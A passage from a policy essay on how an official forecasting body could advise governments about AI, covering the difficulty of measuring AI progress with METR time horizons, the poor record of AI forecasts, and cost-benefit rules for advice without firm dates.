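AI progress has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need such a unit. Test scores do not provide one, because a model that goes from 50% to 60% on an exam may have improved a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the questions it now gets right.

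Time horizons were meant to solve this by using hours, which everyone understands. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that hours are not an even scale either. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold increase next year might therefore be a larger or smaller step than this year's.

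Results from tests can also differ greatly from results at work. Naam compared horizons derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in tests and at work both grew at METR's rate, this gap would put real work about a year and a half behind the tests. Naam thinks there is more time than that suggests, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart implied. Critics replied, among other things, that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

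Measuring AI also gets more expensive as it improves. METR finds out how hard a task is by paying skilled people to do it. Having two people each attempt fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of work for one person. Those tasks might become too easy for the models within months.

All this would make a body's reports easy to dismiss. A minister who disliked a warning could point to a less alarming chart, and nobody could prove them wrong. It would also be hard to tell whether the body was doing its job well. The OBR compares its forecasts with published outcomes every year, and people trust it partly because it is honest about its mistakes.

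The difficulty is smaller for readiness than for capability. A body could measure how many essential services use the same few models, how long each service would take to switch supplier, and what share of tax revenue comes from wages. These figures have clear definitions and come mostly from government records. They would show how much damage trouble could do, though not how soon it might arrive, and a parliament could set targets for them. For capability, the body could choose several measures in advance and publish them all together each time, so that nobody could accuse it of picking the most frightening.

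### Would an official body forecast AI well?

The record of AI forecasts gives little reason to expect that such a mandate would help governments prepare for advanced AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that readers would have done pretty well by taking their claims about the next six months to mean six to eighteen months.

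This complicates the case for independent advice. An official body would probably resemble the superforecasters, who are careful, neutral and used to judging many subjects. The people who came closest in forecasting AI progress had inside knowledge and a financial interest in sounding optimistic. A public body could not simply adopt their forecasts, and civil servants would be right to object if it did. The OBR took its central estimate of AI's effect on growth from published economic research, which shows the kind of caution that has led to poor forecasts in this field.

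Todd's ranking is limited because Todd chose which forecasts to score and had made some of them. It also covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favors anyone who always predicts fast progress, and company leaders might rank last in a slowdown.

Specialists have also had to correct themselves repeatedly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours. The true figure for that model could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR's tests had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. By November METR was reporting 27 hours, close to the original prediction, but it was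 using a new and harder set of tasks, so it is still difficult to say how wrong the prediction was.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have swung further. In April 2025 its researchers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

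Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drastically revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason for the revision was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

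The revision may turn out to be right, but a government would have found it very hard to use. It depended largely on one report whose best evidence is not public, and the forecasters warned that their rushed modelling might contain errors. Eleven days later, Naam used company data to argue that charts of this kind greatly overstate what AI can do. A finance ministry that had planned around the August forecast would have had to start again in November, and might reasonably wonder whether the forecast would change again by February.

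An official body could still collect such forecasts, explain why they disagree, and publish how accurate earlier ones were. Todd, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all assess their own forecasts in public, but they choose when and how. A legal duty to publish these assessments every year, like the OBR's duty to assess its own forecasts, would help ministers judge which forecasters to trust by giving them a regular record of accuracy.

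### Advice without dates

Poor forecasts matter less if the advice would be the same across a wide range of probabilities. A measure is worth taking if the chance of needing it is greater than its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a plan to keep hospitals running without their usual AI supplier costs £1 million and would avoid £20 million of harm in an emergency. It pays for itself if the probability of that emergency is above 5%. Someone who accepted the AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% and a sceptic who put the probability at 10% would both support the plan, so the body could recommend it without deciding which of them was right.

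For expensive measures, the argument does need settling. If rebuilding the tax system cost half as much as the losses it would prevent, it would be worthwhile only at probabilities above 50%, and 50% is in the middle of the same range. A minister given a scenario without a likelihood has a good excuse to wait. It may be sensible to take the cheap first steps, such as drafting the legislation and collecting the data, and to decide in advance what evidence would justify the rest.

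The body could also tie its advice to early warning signs, so that nobody has to predict the year. For example, it could recommend that the Treasury publish options for taxing profits once AI agents start to do a set share of office work in several large companies. The signs must come early enough to act on. Falling tax receipts would be a reliable sign but a late one, so the body would probably also need test results, which would be earlier but unreliable.

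If a body warns every year, without giving dates, that rapid change is possible and nothing dramatic happens, ministers will stop listening. A body with an unprotected budget has reason to keep quiet before that point. Readers also mistake scenarios for predictions. *AI 2027* described one of many possible futures, but in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year and that their median estimates were later. Readers would be even more likely to treat an official scenario as a prediction, since people tend to assume that a government knows something they don't.

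How much scenarios help also depends on who has to use them. A duty to respond could require each department to state publicly which of its plans would fail in each of the Government Office for Science's five futures for 2030. Officials could do this without agreeing on whether or when any of these futures will happen.
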